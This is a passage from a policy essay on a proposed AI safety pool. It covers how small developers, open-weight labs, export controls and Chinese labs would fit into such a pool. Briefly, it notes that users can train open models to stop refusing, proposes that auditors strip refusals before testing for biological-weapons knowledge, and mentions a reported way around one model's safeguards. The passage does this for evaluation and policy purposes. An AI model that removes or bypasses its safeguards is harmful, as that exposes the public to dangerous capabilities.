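Smaller developers have the opposite worry, that the leading labs will write rules to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, said in September that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be left in charge of AI safety (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He considers the risks real but wants the public and governments to find the answers, in consultation with the industry. He also argues that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set everyone else's standards, according to the Greek trade publication Infocom. Cohere later signed the Paris call, so it seems to object less to safety commitments than to who writes them.

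The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also suggests that Amodei's proposals favour companies that can afford them, and it questions the evaluators' independence. The evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies, but the article says some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

A voluntary standard can also become compulsory in practice. In August, the White House agreed a framework with large AI companies for reviewing models before release, but didn't publish it. Open-weight models appear to be left out (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). That spares their developers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. A pool's audit certificate could similarly disadvantage labs without one if banks and government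 departments bought only from certified labs.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies to critics of regulation that plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules. This doesn't fully answer Gomez, because an industry can thrive while its small companies disappear. A better reply is that a pool, unlike most regulation, gives small developers something valuable. A developer that spends $60 million a year on training would save $20 million with Lab A's method. Joining would make it more competitive if audits cost $5 million, but if they cost $25 million, it would stay out and get neither the method nor the certificate.

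So the pool would need to admit any developer that meets its terms, which competition law already favours, and keep costs down for small members. One option is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's proposed federal rules would cover only developers that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

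But size is an unreliable guide to danger. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, below Anthropic's threshold, yet the model scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150. A safer rule would give every member's model a cheap screening test and require a full audit only if the result is worrying. Anthropic also proposes moving towards thresholds based on capability. Larger members could pay for small members' audits out of licence fees, much as richer countries pay poorer ones to comply with the Montreal Protocol.

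Open-weight developers would need different conditions as well as cheaper ones. Requiring a lab to guard weights it plans to give away makes no sense. But the test before release should be stricter, because the developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. In the invented pool, a model could pass the biological weapons test by refusing to answer. Users of an open model can often train it to stop refusing, so the auditor should remove the refusals before testing what the model knows. A developer whose model failed could still sell supervised access to it.

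Some open-weight developers would see even this as an attack on their business. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wrote that AI not controlled by its users is "just another piece of tech oligarchy control", according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. His concern about power is reasonable, but a model that can help build a biological weapon is still unsafe to release.

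Someone also has to decide whether a developer has passed. Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August, has been working on a standards body run as a public-private partnership. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* objects that AI companies would have too much influence over how the body operates and is financed. A pool could address this objection by letting its members advise on the tests but giving the votes to people with no stake in any lab, including some nominated by open-weight developers.

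### When governments forbid sharing

Governments have their own interests and can change the terms abruptly, so a government agency may be less neutral than it seems. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amodei had refused to withdraw the model voluntarily, saying the flaw was too narrow to justify that.

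Anthropic could not block only foreign users and foreign employees in real time, so it removed public access to both models worldwide. The Commerce Department let about 100 American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June, but reserved the right to reconsider.

Those controls concerned access to models, but American export law can also cover technical knowledge. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. If the government controlled Lab A's training method, Lab A might need a licence before sharing it with Cohere in Canada, or with an American lab that let foreign engineers see it. The rules generally don't cover published information, so Lab A could be allowed to publish a method but not to share it privately with a foreign lab that had accepted audits.

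Foreign labs would have good reason to worry about relying on an American pool. Gomez described the choice facing the leaders of the G7 countries that June as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom". A contract could reassure these labs a little by stating what happens if a government stops a delivery. The foreign lab should owe nothing for research it hasn't received, but should keep its commitments for any model it has already trained with the pool's methods.

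### Whether Chinese labs could join

A pool without Chinese labs would leave out some of its members' most important competitors. In May, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on some important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Chinese labs would have a reason to join, since a method that saves computing power is especially useful to companies that can't easily buy advanced chips.

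Full membership looks unlikely for now. The American government would very probably block the transfer of an important training method to China. Each government would also be reluctant to let auditors chosen by the other country read a leading lab's code and internal messages.

The order in which labs would join is another obstacle. Amodei wants labs in democratic countries to coordinate first and China to come in later. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called this plan an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. A Chinese lab that joined later would have to accept rules written by its competitors, which is much the same objection Gomez makes. Inviting Chinese experts to help write the tests from the beginning would be an easy way to reduce this problem, even if their labs could not receive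 the research.

A more realistic arrangement is a limited membership that covers warnings and safety tests but not capability advances. Chinese labs would agree to run common tests before releasing a model and to report serious incidents. Their incentive to join would be weak, because they would get little that helps them compete. Governments could strengthen it by buying only tested models, a milder version of the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, but people could still download untested ones. As with other safety research, Lab A should probably share its basic tests for dangerous biological knowledge with Chinese labs even if they refuse to join.
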